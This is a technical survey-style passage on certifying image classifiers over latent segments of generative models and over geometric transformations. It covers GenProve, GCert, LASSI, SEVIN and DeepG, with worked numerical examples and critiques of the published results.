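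A typical problem starts with a photograph of a head turned to one side and its mirror image. An autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses the two photographs into short latent vectors e₁ and e₂. The decoder turns latent vectors back into images, and the points on the line segment between e₁ and e₂ become pictures of the head at intermediate angles. A third network, the attribute detector, classifies each picture by whether it has some attribute, such as baldness. The aim is to prove that the detector's output is the same for every picture along the segment.

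The decoder and the detector together form one ReLU network whose input is the latent vector, so ExactLine applies in principle, but the number of affine pieces makes it difficult to use. If the decoder were affine on the whole segment, every intermediate picture would be a pixel-by-pixel blend of the two ends. To show a head turning, the decoder's output path has to bend many times, and Mirman and colleagues expect better decoders to produce more pieces. The detector then divides these pieces further.

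A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, which take up about 49 kilobytes when stored as 32-bit numbers. The graphics card in the preprint's experiments has 12 gigabytes of memory, which could hold about 240,000 such pictures if it stored nothing else.

### Splitting, boxing and merging

GenProve keeps a list of regions that together contain every value the path can take at the current layer. Each region is a segment or a box. The list starts with the latent segment alone, and the program updates it layer by layer:

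1. Before some layers, it replaces chosen segments with their bounding boxes and merges neighbouring boxes into one.
2. It splits each remaining segment wherever a ReLU's input changes sign, as ExactLine does.
3. It runs the ends of the segments through the layer and sends the boxes through by interval bound propagation.

The program can store a box as a centre c and a radius r for each coordinate. An affine map Ax + b sends it to a box with centre Ac + b and radius |A|r, where |A| is A with each entry replaced by its absolute value.

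A segment can split again at every layer, but a box stays a single region through all the remaining layers, however many neurons change sign inside it. Using boxes therefore saves memory, but a box also contains values that the path never takes. Its bounds widen from layer to layer, so they widen more if the program creates the box early.

At the output, GenProve checks the property on every region. If the property holds on all of them, it holds on the whole latent segment, because the regions together contain every output from that segment. GenProve is therefore sound in exact arithmetic. It is not complete, because a box may contain wrong outputs that the path avoids. But a wrong output on a remaining segment is a real counterexample, because GenProve computes those segments exactly.

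GenProve does the same computation as ExactLine if it never creates a box, and becomes ordinary interval bound propagation if it encloses the latent segment in a box before the first layer. The settings in between give up some precision to save memory. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trade-off across incomplete verifiers in general, where the more precise ones require more computation. With GenProve, the user can adjust the trade-off within a single method.

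The list as a whole does not have to be convex, so it can follow a bent path without including the points on the straight line between the path's two ends.

### Which pieces to box

No side of a bounding box is longer than the piece inside it, so boxing a short piece adds little imprecision. GenProve therefore boxes the shortest pieces first. The setting p determines what share of the pieces count as short enough to box, and k limits how many pieces go into one box.

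Before each convolutional layer, the program looks for chains of connected segments with more than 1,000 end points. Suppose a chain has t end points. The program walks along it and boxes each segment until

- it reaches a segment longer than a share p of the segments in the chain,
- it has visited more than t/k end points, or
- the chain ends.

It then merges the boxes from this walk into one, leaves the next segment as it is, and starts a new walk after that segment.

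A chain of 5,000 pieces has 5,001 end points. With p = 0.95 and k = 25, the program can box all but the 250 longest pieces, and one box can cover about 200 end points. If the long pieces are evenly spaced, the program boxes 19 short pieces on each walk and then stops at a long one. This leaves 250 boxes and 250 separate segments. Each box or segment takes two stored points, so the number of stored points falls from 5,001 to 1,000.

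With p = 0.02, only the 100 shortest segments qualify for boxing. If they lie far apart, boxing them saves nothing at that layer, because the neighbouring segments still need the same end points. Boxing can still help at later layers, since the boxes will not split. The saving is larger if the short segments lie next to each other.

GenProve starts with precise settings and relaxes them only if the graphics card runs out of memory. When that happens, it multiplies p by 1.5 or 3, depending on the experiment, lowers k by 5%, and starts again. Mirman and colleagues chose this order because they sometimes ran out of memory but rarely out of time. The settings they report for their CelebA experiments are therefore starting values, and individual runs may have used coarser ones.

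### Bounds on the robust fraction

Even when the property fails on part of the latent segment, GenProve can bound the robust fraction, which is the share of the segment where the property holds. It weights each region by the share of the latent segment that the region represents, so the whole segment starts with weight 1. When GenProve splits a segment, it divides the weight in proportion to the lengths of the parts, since affine maps preserve ratios along a line. A box gets the sum of the weights of the pieces it replaces.

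On a segment, the program knows exactly how the weight is spread. In a box, it knows only the total, so all of the weight could lie at any point of the box. Let e be the total weight of the parts of segments on which the property holds. Then

lower bound = e + the weight of all boxes on which the property holds everywhere,

upper bound = e + the weight of all boxes on which the property holds somewhere.

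The gap between the bounds is the total weight of the boxes that contain both right and wrong outputs. Adding boxes far from the decision boundary does not widen the gap.

An upper bound below 1 proves that the property fails somewhere on the segment. A lower bound of 1 is not quite a certificate, because a single failing point has length zero and does not reduce the fraction. For a full certificate, the program has to check that the property holds at every point of every region.

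The program has to carry the weights through every layer because a probability statement about the decoder alone is not enough. Suppose 95% of the decoded pictures lie in some set, and the detector is right on 90% of that set. The pictures could still be concentrated in the remaining 10%. This problem doesn't arise in a proof without probabilities, because if every decoded picture lies in a set and the detector is right on all of that set, it is right on every decoded picture.

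### A chain of four pieces

Mirman and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a decoder that outputs only two numbers, x and y. Its output follows a chain of four straight pieces through the points

(1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5), (3.5, 2),

with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The classifier applies a ReLU to both numbers and then computes two scores:

first score = 0.5x + 0.5y

second score = x − 0.25y

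The property is that the first score is higher.

The first piece of the chain crosses x = 0 halfway along, and so does the third. The program splits both there and halves their weights. After the ReLU, there are six pieces:

| Piece | Weight | First score minus second score at the two ends |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) to (0, 2.5) | 0.1 | 1 and 1.875 |
| (0, 2.5) to (0, 3) | 0.1 | 1.875 and 2.25 |
| (0, 3) to (0, 3.5) | 0.2 | 2.25 and 2.625 |
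| (0, 3.5) to (0, 4) | 0.1 | 2.625 and 3 |
| (0, 4) to (1, 4.5) | 0.1 | 3 and 2.875 |
| (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2) | 0.4 | 2.875 and −0.25 |

The first five pieces are short and close together, so the program replaces them with one box, in which x runs from 0 to 1 and y from 2 to 4.5. The box has weight 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6. The program stores four points, two for the box and two for the last segment, instead of the seven points of the full chain.

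In the box, the first score lies between 1 and 2.75 and the second between −1.125 and 0.5. The first score is therefore always higher, and the box's whole weight of 0.6 counts toward the lower bound. The last segment ends at (3.5, 2), where the scores are 2.75 and 3, so the property fails there. If we count only regions on which the property holds everywhere, the lower bound is 0.6, as in the preprint.

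The program can compute tighter bounds by using how the weight is spread along the last segment. The difference between the scores falls steadily from 2.875 to −0.25, reaching zero 2.875/3.125 = 92% of the way along. The part before that point adds 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.368, so both bounds equal the exact robust fraction, 0.968, and using the box loses no precision.

A badly placed box loosens the bounds. Suppose the program also boxes the second half of the last segment, from (2.25, 3.25) to (3.5, 2). This box has weight 0.2 and contains both right and wrong outputs, so the lower bound falls to 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and the upper bound rises to 1. If one box encloses all six pieces, the bounds are 0 and 1, which give no information.

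A piece's weight is the share of the latent segment it represents, not its length. In the original chain, the first piece is about 2.24 long and the second is 0.5 long, but both have weight 0.2 because each represents a fifth of the latent segment. The robust fraction is therefore also a share of the latent segment, and much of that fraction can come from a stretch where the picture hardly changes.

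### Guaranteed bounds and confidence intervals

One can also estimate the robust fraction by running the network at random points of the latent segment and counting how often the property holds. A Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, then contains the true fraction with at least a chosen probability, which Mirman and colleagues set to 99.99%.

The number of samples needed depends on the fraction. For a 99.99% interval of width 0.002, it takes roughly

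- 3.8 million samples if the property holds on half of the segment,
- 150,000 if it holds on 99%,
- 5,000 if every sample succeeds.

In the last case, the interval runs from about 0.998 to 1. More samples narrow it but never turn it into a certificate.

The confidence level also applies to each interval separately. With 100 segments and 40 attributes there are 4,000 intervals, and the chance that at least one misses the true value could be as high as 40%. GenProve's bounds always contain the true value, apart from rounding errors.

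Peychev's *Latent Space Smoothing* certifies that a classifier treats people alike when their photographs differ along a latent direction such as paleness. The method relies on random samples, so its guarantee also holds only with high probability.

Sampling needs almost no memory and works for any network, including one whose weights are secret, whereas GenProve requires access to the weights and piecewise affine layers.

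### Experiments on faces and digits

The main experiments use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. The decoder has 74,128 neurons and the attribute detector has 24,676, for a total of about 98,800. ExactLine is often fast on classifiers of comparable size, so the number of neurons alone does not explain why it struggles here.

In the first experiment, Mirman and colleagues chose 100 pairs of photographs, each showing the same celebrity with the same attribute labels. For each pair and attribute, they bounded the share of the latent segment on which the detector gives the same answer as it does at the first endpoint. They averaged the bounds over all pairs and attributes. Each method had 60 seconds per problem. If it ran out of time or memory, they recorded its bounds as 0 and 1.

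They ran a similar comparison on MNIST, using smaller networks so that more precise zonotope methods would fit on the graphics card. The preprint gives conflicting sizes for these networks. The appendix's figures, 14,512 neurons for the decoder and 4,804 for the detector, match the layers it lists.

| Method | CelebA | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| GenProve | average width below 0.002, in under 30 seconds | less than half the time of the exact method |
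| Exact method | often ran out of memory | exact fractions for all pairs |
| Sampling | often ran out of time | not tested |
| Zonotope methods | proved nothing | proved nothing |

The CelebA results are good evidence that boxes solve the memory problem, but weaker evidence about how GenProve compares with sampling. When sampling ran out of time, the scoring rule replaced the interval it had reached with the widest possible one. When the fraction is near one half, an interval of width 0.01 needs only about a twenty-fifth as many samples as one of width 0.002, so many of the discarded intervals may have been narrow enough to be useful. Mirman and colleagues also ran the sampling twice, once to estimate the number of samples needed and once to get the result. This avoids overstating the confidence, which can happen when sampling stops as soon as an interval looks narrow enough, but it takes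 longer.

The zonotope methods seem to have been run on each latent segment as a whole. They might have proved something if the segment had first been cut into short parts, which is the usual remedy for curved paths. The exact method fit in memory on the MNIST networks, so a user who can wait twice as long does not need boxes for those networks.

### Turning heads and added moustaches

The second experiment compares four autoencoders on one photograph and its mirror image. None of the detector's 40 attributes describes which way the head points, so ideally its answers should stay the same as the head turns. GenProve proved that at least 32 of the attributes stay the same and correct along the whole path. Every attribute that it failed to certify did change somewhere on the path, so the boxes caused none of the failures.

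Mirman and colleagues also bounded the robust fraction, averaged over the attributes. Each calculation took less than 50 seconds, and the widest gap between the bounds was below 0.000003. But the program uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors in the weights or scores could matter when the gap is this small.

The third experiment added a moustache to a face by moving the face's latent vector by twice a "moustache" direction, which was computed from 80,000 training images. GenProve proved that 30 of the 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", stay the same along the whole segment. The attribute "no beard" changes, and its robust fraction lies between 0.83522 and 0.83528.

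The result for "no beard" may not be the detector's fault. The decoder may have drawn some beard along with the moustache, in which case the detector was right to change its answer. GenProve checks only whether the two networks agree, so we can attribute an error to one only if we assume the other is correct.

A stable answer can also be uninformative. Singh and colleagues point out that a classifier that gives every input the same label is robust but very inaccurate. A detector that never reports baldness would pass the head-turning test on every photograph of a person with hair. The count of 32 attributes is therefore more meaningful alongside the detector's accuracy on ordinary photographs. Both experiments follow a single face, so they show that the method works but not how often detectors fail on other faces.

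Later researchers have built on these methods. Yuan and colleagues represent many kinds of image change as directions in a latent space. *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper* (Yuan, 2023) provides scripts that combine this representation with GenProve, ExactLine and ERAN, a verifier based on convex relaxations. In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications*, Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) instead add an invertible encoding head to the network they verify, aiming to reduce the computation needed for proofs over latent sets and make the proofs less dependent on how well a decoder reconstructs images.

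### When a proved 99% is useful

A proof that the detector is right on at least 99% of a latent segment limits how often it fails when no adversary chooses the inputs. If a camera films a head turning at a rate that matches the latent segment, and the turn takes 300 frames, at most about three frames will be wrong, which a system that combines answers from many frames can tolerate. The bounds also help compare networks. If one detector's lower bound is above another's upper bound, the first is right on a larger share of the segment, with no statistical uncertainty.

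Both uses assume that inputs are spread evenly along the latent segment. If they are not, but no part of the segment comes up more than c times as often as it would under an even spread, the probability of a failure is at most c times the share of the segment that fails. For example, if c = 5 and 1% of the segment fails, the probability is at most 5%. If the true distribution is known, the program can also start with several segments weighted to match it.

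This reasoning fails when an adversary picks the input, because the adversary can choose a failing point every time and no finite c applies. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) note in *TSS* that motivated adversaries can mislead classifiers with semantic transformations, which are visible changes such as rotation. For example, someone trying to fool a face detector may be able to hold their head at an angle where it fails.

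If 1% of the segment fails, finding that angle is easy, because 459 random attempts have a 99% chance of hitting a failure. If only a millionth of the segment fails, random search takes about a million attempts on average, but an attacker who has the weights can run ExactLine or GenProve to look for the failure directly. Only a certificate for the whole segment is enough against such an attacker.

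The 99% is harder to interpret because it is an average over many segments. One network could be right on all of 99 segments and wrong on all of the hundredth, while another could fail on 1% of each, and both would average 99%. If each segment belongs to a different person's face, an adversary who controls only the head angle can fool the first network for one person and the second for all 100. Singh and colleagues describe safety standards that require a network to satisfy a large share of its specifications. If each specification covers one whole segment, the first network satisfies 99 of them and the second satisfies none.

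## What a segment in a generative model's latent space represents

GenProve certified 32 attributes of a face along a latent segment whose decoded pictures show a head turning. The certificate covers only the pictures that the decoder produces from that segment. If the decoder also ages the face slightly or skips some angles, the proof is still correct for those pictures, but it does not certify the attributes for a head that simply turns through every angle.

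Let D be the set of decoded images and W the set of images the user has in mind, such as all photographs of this person at the intermediate angles.

- If D contains all of W, a certificate for D also covers W.
- If W contains all of D, every counterexample in D is a genuine error.

A verifier checks neither condition, because it receives two networks and a latent segment but no definition of W.

### Objections to joining two encodings

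Yuan and colleagues object to building a latent segment from two images, as in the head-turning experiment, because the user may not have a second image. Testing a classifier on a dog as it lies down would require pictures of the same dog standing and lying down. The path between the two images can also change other attributes, such as a face's apparent gender, or leave the intended range. Between an image and a copy rotated by 30 degrees, the decoder may produce an image rotated by 90 degrees.

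Their own tool, GCert, starts from one image and moves its latent point z in a chosen direction s. With a decoder G, the image at strength t is

G(z + t·s), for t between 0 and a chosen maximum.

The direction comes from the decoder, which was trained on images of many dogs in many postures, so the user doesn't need a second picture of this dog. But GCert can only change features that vary across the decoder's training images. Yuan and colleagues tested this on artificial pictures of a square. The largest change in the training set limited the largest change the decoder could make, although the decoder could produce intermediate values missing from the training set.

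### Finding a direction that changes one thing

GCert looks for directions that change one attribute and leave the others unchanged, a property that Yuan and colleagues call independence. For a tiny step Δ from z, the image changes by approximately JΔ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each pixel value changes with each latent coordinate.

Suppose a decoder has two latent coordinates and produces three pixels, two for the eyes and one for the mouth:

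eye 1 = z₁ + z₂, eye 2 = z₁ + z₂, mouth = z₁ − z₂.

Changing z₁ alone changes all three pixels. The matrix JᵀJ has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1). A step along (1, 1) changes only the eyes, and a step along (1, −1) changes only the mouth.

In a real decoder, many directions have almost no effect on the image. GCert therefore splits JᵀJ into a low-rank matrix and a noise matrix, and applies singular value decomposition to the low-rank part. This gives perpendicular directions, some of which change the image and some of which do not. Yuan and colleagues found about 35 directions that change the image for 256×256 face photographs, but only two to four for CIFAR-10.

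To change one region, such as the eyes, GCert computes one Jacobian for that region and another for the rest of the image. It then projects the region's directions onto those that leave the rest unchanged. In the small example, (1, 1) is the only direction that leaves the mouth unchanged, and it is also the direction that changes the eyes.

The Jacobian at z describes only tiny steps from z. In a ReLU decoder, it stays constant up to the first breakpoint and can change there. If we add max(z₁ + z₂ − 1, 0) to the mouth pixel in the example, the Jacobian at (0, 0) stays the same, but a long enough move from there along (1, 1) now changes the mouth as well as the eyes.

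Perpendicular directions also separate changes in pixels, but those changes may not correspond to separate attributes. If most people with grey hair in the training photographs also have wrinkles, one direction may change both. The calculation doesn't name the attributes, so a person has to look at decoded images to decide what each direction changes. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can automatically determine whether a given change of this kind is present or how strong it is.

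### Retraining the decoder for continuity

GCert's other requirement, continuity, is that the image changes gradually along the segment. Yuan and colleagues ask for a constant C such that, for any latent points z and z′,

d(z, z′)/C ≤ d(G(z), G(z′)) ≤ C·d(z, z′),

where d is distance. The upper bound rules out sudden jumps, and the lower bound ensures that different latent points give different images. The distance between images should measure how much their content differs, but Yuan and colleagues give no formula for it.

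They retrain the decoder with an extra penalty. At each training step, the program picks two random latent points z₀ and z₁ and a third point a share λ of the way from z₀ to z₁. The penalty is the distance between the image decoded from the third point and the blend

(1 − λ)·G(z₀) + λ·G(z₁).

(The printed formula has a minus sign before the first term, apparently by mistake, since the explanation beside it fits only a plus sign.) The penalty shortens the curve that the decoded images follow, which brings it closer to a straight line, the shortest path between two images.

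If the penalty were zero everywhere, every latent segment would decode to a pixel-by-pixel blend of its two end images, which is what people use generative models to avoid. A decoder that rotates a digit correctly cannot reach zero, because pixel values do not change linearly under rotation. The original training loss favours realistic images and so works against the penalty, and the retrained decoder is a compromise between the two.

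Yuan and colleagues estimated C from 10,000 inputs for each of several decoders and reported values from 2 to 5, but C could be larger for other inputs. The lower bound cannot hold for all pairs of latent points, because GCert relies on some directions that leave the image unchanged. It can hold only along directions that change the image, which is all a GCert segment requires.

### Does continuity produce the right images?

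Suppose G(z) is the original image and G(z′) is that image rotated by 30 degrees. Yuan and colleagues argue that, given continuity and independence, the segment from z to z′ decodes to all rotations up to 30 degrees and nothing else. They reason that a missing rotation would require two latent points to share an image, which the lower bound rules out, and that an unwanted image would require the decoded path to jump, which the upper bound rules out.

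Neither conclusion follows. Let u be the rotation as a share of 30 degrees and v the extra thickness of the digit's strokes, and suppose the image at position t on the segment has

u = t, v = t²(1 − t).

Between positions t and s, u differs by |t − s| and v by at most |t − s|. The distance between the two images therefore lies between |t − s| and √2·|t − s|, so no two positions share an image and the path never jumps. Continuity holds with C = √2, or about 1.41, which is better than any value Yuan and colleagues measured. Both end images are correct, but the strokes are too thick everywhere between them, so the segment contains none of the true rotations strictly between 0 and 30 degrees.

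Independence should exclude this case, but a Jacobian computed at the original image would not detect it, because v has slope zero at t = 0 and the thickness starts to change only after that point.

A small C limits how far the path can stray. The decoded path is at most C times as long as the latent segment, and the two end images are at least 1/C of the segment's length apart. The path can therefore be at most C² times as long as the distance between its ends, or four times for C = 2 and 25 times for C = 5.

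ExactLine, applied to the decoder and classifier as one network, is complete relative to any piecewise affine decoder, retrained or not. Completeness relative to the world would also require D and W to be the same set. For rotation, a formula defines W, so a user can at least measure how D differs from it. W has no such definition for a change like opening someone's eyes, so nobody can prove that the decoder produces the right images.

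If D only comes close to W, a large enough margin on D can still certify W, just as it can cover camera noise around a segment. When every image in W is within a distance ρ of some image in D, a margin above Lρ on all decoded images is enough, where L again limits how fast the margin changes. Even the original photograph may need this extra margin, since many decoders reproduce it only approximately, but the user can check that one image by running the classifier on it.

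### GCert's experiments

GCert passes the decoder and classifier to an existing verifier as a single network. A decoder usually ends with a sigmoid or tanh, which keeps pixel values within range but is not piecewise linear. Yuan and colleagues replace it with max(1 − max(x, 0), 0), which is piecewise linear and stays between 0 and 1. Adding the decoder roughly doubles the number of layers, so for a classifier with l layers of d neurons, the bound on the number of linear pieces rises from about d^l to d^(2l).

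The decoded images were checked by measuring the angle, position and size of the smallest rectangle enclosing each digit. In 10,000 checks at random points on latent segments, no measurement fell outside the range set by the segment's two ends. This is good evidence against the 90-degree detour, but it doesn't test whether every angle between the two ends occurs, and the rectangles give little information about the shape of the strokes.

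In their introduction, Yuan and colleagues say that their input regions are about 60% tighter than the best earlier results for geometric changes. The evidence is a comparison with DeepG, a tool that bounds the pixel values of transformed images directly. For 100 handwritten digits, they measured the average gap between the lowest and highest value of each pixel:

| Change | DeepG | GCert | Reduction | DeepG / GCert |
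|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by up to 30 degrees | 0.120 | 0.075 | 38% | 1.60 |
| Shift by up to 4 pixels | 0.144 | 0.087 | 40% | 1.66 |

GCert's ranges are about 40% narrower than DeepG's, which matches the figure in the paper's results section. The 60% figure seems to come from using GCert's ranges as the baseline, since DeepG's are 60% to 66% wider.

The two tools also bound different sets of images. DeepG's ranges must contain every image the rotation formula gives, while GCert's ranges contain the images its decoder produces. If the decoder leaves out some rotations, GCert's ranges become narrower, so narrower ranges alone don't show that GCert describes rotation more precisely. A fairer comparison would also check how many correctly rotated images fall inside GCert's ranges.

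For complete certification, Yuan and colleagues combined GCert with ExactLine and found the largest change that each of four digit classifiers tolerates, averaged over 100 images:

| Layers | Transformed images in training | Rotation | Shift (pixels) | Scaling | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected | no | 41.1° | 6.5 | 32% | 0.98 s |
| 2 convolutional, 1 fully connected | no | 52.9° | 7.6 | 39% | 1.76 s |
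| 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected | no | 72.3° | 9.1 | 44% | 3.86 s |
| 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected | yes | 90.0° | 9.3 | 51% | 3.85 s |

They conclude that convolutional layers, depth and training on transformed images all improve robustness. The last two rows support the conclusion about training, because those networks have the same layers. The evidence about depth is weaker, because the third network also has more convolutional layers than the second, and each row describes only one network.

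They also used GenProve to test a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person. Across 100 pairs, the network's answer stayed the same on 97.6% to 100% of the segment when the head turned, but on only 60.3% to 69.7% when the eyes opened or closed or the person gained glasses. As with the added moustache, the decoder may be part of the cause, here by changing the person's identity along with the eyes.

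For driving, a separate generator was trained for each kind of weather, using photographs taken in good and bad conditions that did not have to show the same scenes. The segment varies a single number, the strength of the weather effect. On 500 road images, ERAN proved that a steering network keeps its decision in 96.2% of cases with light fog and 61.7% with heavy fog. Some of the unproved cases may be due to ERAN's loose bounds rather than wrong steering.

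### Similar people on a latent segment

Fairness is a natural use for latent segments because the user may want to vary one attribute of a person and nothing else. Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, certify this kind of fairness with a sampling method called LASSI. For a photograph with latent point z, the similar people are the decoded images of

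z + t·a, for t between −ε and ε,

where a is the direction of a sensitive attribute such as pale skin. The simplest way to find a is to average the latent points of photographs with the attribute and subtract the average of those without it.

LASSI uses Glow, a generative model whose encoder and decoder are exact inverses, so the original photograph is always on the decoded path. Unlike most latent spaces, Glow's has as many dimensions as the image, 12,288 for a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels. The certificate works as follows:

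1. A network turns latent points into lists of 512 numbers, called representations. Its training pushes the representations of similar people close together.
2. The program adds random noise to t many times and finds the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of the resulting representations. From these samples it calculates a radius d within which the smoothed representations of the whole segment lie.
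3. It adds random noise to the representation at that centre and takes the classifier's most frequent label. The frequencies give a radius r within which this label cannot change.
4. If d is smaller than r, everyone on the segment gets the same label.

With the paper's settings, each certificate holds with at least 98.9% probability. It applies to the system with the added noise, not to the original classifier.

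Peychev and colleagues tested LASSI on 312 CelebA photographs. On the task of recognising a smile regardless of skin tone, it certified 98.0% of them, compared with 0.6% for an ordinarily trained system, while accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 85.9%. But the ordinary system may also treat many of the uncertified photographs fairly, since for 78.4% of all the photographs it gave the same label at both ends of the segment as at the original image. The share it treats fairly could therefore be between about 0.6% and 78.4%, and much of LASSI's advantage may be that its fairness is easier to prove.

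The result also depends heavily on the choice of direction a. When Peychev and colleagues used a direction perpendicular to the boundary of a linear classifier for pale skin, the certified share for the ordinary system rose from 0.6% to 34.0%, although the segments were almost as long as before. With a direction that accounts for correlations between skin tone and smiling, the share was 89.0%. All three directions represent "pale skin", so a fairness certificate means little unless the reader knows which direction was used.

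In LASSI, a regulator can choose the generative model, the direction and ε, and the resulting segment defines which people count as similar. This removes the gap between D and W by definition. But Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that a human observer may also see people outside the segment as similar, and that certificates may not hold in the real world.

The LASSI paper tested this on computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, which include true images of each object at 15 orientations. The latent set combined 49 directions instead of one. LASSI certified 81.3% of 300 test images, or about 244. For one image, the classifier gave different answers at different true orientations, and LASSI certified none of that object's 15 views. This is encouraging, but simple shapes are much easier to generate than faces, and CelebA has no photographs of the same person with different skin tones.

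### Steering from camera images

A latent region can also have more than one dimension. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) verify networks that steer a simulated car using images from its front camera. Their method, SEVIN, compresses each 80-by-64-pixel image into eight latent coordinates, groups the latent points by the steering action recorded with each image, and encloses each group in a convex region. Because each region is convex, a proof over it covers every latent segment between two of its points.

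An eight-dimensional region splits into many more pieces than a segment does, so the verification uses α,β-CROWN instead of exact enumeration. For two controllers, α,β-CROWN proved all five properties for ordinary images in less than a second each. One of these properties is that the controller does not steer left anywhere in the region for right turns. Some properties failed when the generative model was also trained on images with altered brightness or motion blur.

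Proofs over boxes of pixels took roughly seven to eleven times as long as the matching proofs over latent regions. But the two kinds of proof cover different images, so the faster kind does not replace the slower one.

Parameshwaran and Wang prove that the lowest steering value over the decoded images equals the lowest value of the combined network over the latent region, which holds for any decoder. They then treat the result as equally valid for the real camera images, which requires assuming that the controller gives nearly the same output for an image and its reconstruction. They aim for a difference of about 1%.

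Suppose the controller's steering output on a real image differs by at most δ from its output on the image generated from the corresponding latent point. If the combined network never outputs a value below 0 over a region of latent space, the controller could still output −δ on a real image whose latent point lies in that region. To rule out negative values on such images, the verifier has to prove that the combined network's output is at least δ. Even that proof may not cover every real image, because δ is measured on a finite set of images and the difference could be larger on others.

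Real images can also fall outside the region. SEVIN builds each region from latent points within two standard deviations of the group's average, then enlarges it slightly, so unusual road scenes may not be in it. A point between two right-turn images might also decode to a straight road. The decoder's continuity only ensures that the picture changes gradually, which doesn't support Parameshwaran and Wang's argument that such a point must belong to a right turn.

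A more faithful decoder would reduce these problems, but it may be harder to verify. Diffusion models, for example, produce very realistic images by running a large network many times in sequence. An exact verifier must treat those runs as one very deep network, often with attention layers, which are not piecewise linear. Sampling methods such as LASSI's avoid this difficulty because they only require running the model, but LASSI's proof also requires the encoder and decoder to be exact inverses.

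## Rotations and other changes that trace curves

Rotating a picture follows an exact formula, unlike changes such as a dog lying down or a person opening their eyes. A verifier can therefore prove a property for every rotated copy of a photograph without relying on a decoder to generate the copies correctly. But the copies lie on a curve in input space, so ExactLine cannot process them directly. Most methods cut the range of angles into short intervals, enclose the images from each interval in a convex set, and run a verifier on each set.

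### The value of a rotated pixel

To rotate a picture by an angle θ, a program works backwards from the new picture. With the origin at the centre, the new pixel at position (u, v) takes its value from this point of the original picture:

u′ = u·cos θ + v·sin θ

v′ = v·cos θ − u·sin θ

This point usually lies between pixels, so the program averages the four nearest ones. In bilinear interpolation, the original pixel at (k, l) has the weight

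max(0, 1 − |u′ − k|) · max(0, 1 − |v′ − l|).

If the point is 0.3 of the way across and 0.6 of the way up the cell between four pixels, the weights are 0.28, 0.12, 0.42 and 0.18, which add up to 1. Points outside the original picture usually count as black.

As long as (u′, v′) stays in one cell, multiplying out the weights gives a pixel value of the form

a + b·cos θ + c·sin θ + d·cos 2θ + e·sin 2θ,

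where the five constants depend on the pixel's position and on the four original values. This is a smooth curve. When the point enters the next cell, the constants change, which can put a kink in the curve. Pixels far from the centre pass through many cells. During a turn of 60 degrees, a point 14 pixels from the centre travels about 15 pixel widths.

Scaling, shearing and shifting use the same interpolation with a different formula for u′ and v′. Horizontal shifts and shears are easier than rotation because v′ stays fixed on one row of pixels. Each pixel's value then changes at a constant rate between kinks, so the images form a chain of line segments. ExactLine can check each segment exactly.

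### A quarter circle

A two-pixel image can show why curves are harder than segments. If its pixel values are x = cos θ and y = sin θ, the image moves along a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1) as θ increases from 0 to 90 degrees.

The midpoint of the straight segment between these ends is (0.5, 0.5). It is 0.707 from the origin, while every point of the arc is at distance 1, so the midpoint is not on the arc. The segment and the arc meet only at their ends.

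Suppose a classifier has margin 1.2 − x − y. On the segment, x + y is always 1, so the margin is 0.2 and ExactLine certifies the segment. On the arc, x + y rises to 1.414 at 45 degrees, where the margin is about −0.21. The classifier is wrong at every angle between about 13 and 77 degrees, even though the certificate for the segment is correct. Conversely, a classifier with margin max(x, y) − 0.6 is right on the whole arc but wrong at (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint of the segment.

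The smallest box that encloses the arc runs from 0 to 1 in both coordinates and has area 1. If we cut the range of angles at 45 degrees and enclose each half separately, each box has sides of 0.293 and 0.707, and the total area is about 0.41. If we use k equal intervals, the total area is tan(45°/k), which is about 0.08 when k is 10.

Boxes still lose information. For example, the margin 1.5 − x − y is at least 0.086 on the arc, but the single box contains the point (1, 1), where the margin is −0.5. With two boxes, the worst corner is (1, 0.707), where it is about −0.21. Proving that the margin is positive takes thirteen equal intervals.

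Linear bounds in the angle prove it in one pass. With θ in radians, the tangents to the two curves at 45 degrees give

x ≤ 0.707 − 0.707·(θ − π/4)

y ≤ 0.707 + 0.707·(θ − π/4).

Both curves bend downwards, so they never go above their tangents. When we add the two tangent bounds, the terms with θ cancel, leaving x + y ≤ 1.414. The margin is therefore at least 0.086, which is its exact minimum. These bounds capture how x falls as y rises, whereas a box treats the two pixels as independent.

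### DeepG

A pixel in a real picture follows a more complicated curve, and a tangent may cross it. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, which computes valid lower and upper linear bounds for each pixel's curve. The steps below find the lower bound, and the upper one works the same way.

1. **Fit a line to samples.** The program computes the pixel's value at several angles. It then looks for the line that is as close as possible to these values on average without going above any of them. This is a linear program with two unknowns, the slope and the starting value.
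2. **Bound the error between samples.** The line may be above the true curve at angles that the program did not sample. The error at an angle is the height of the line minus the pixel's value. If the error changes by at most L per radian, then on an interval of width w it is at most its value at the midpoint plus Lw/2. The program repeatedly splits the interval with the highest such bound, until the bound is within a chosen tolerance of the largest error it has found.
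3. **Shift the line.** The program lowers the line by the bound on the error, which makes it valid at every angle in the interval.
4. **Run the verifier.** The program passes the lines for all pixels to DeepPoly, which tries to prove that the label stays the same.

Balunović and colleagues work through the example of one pixel in a handwritten digit, as the digit rotates by up to π/4 radians, or 45 degrees:

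| Angle in radians | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
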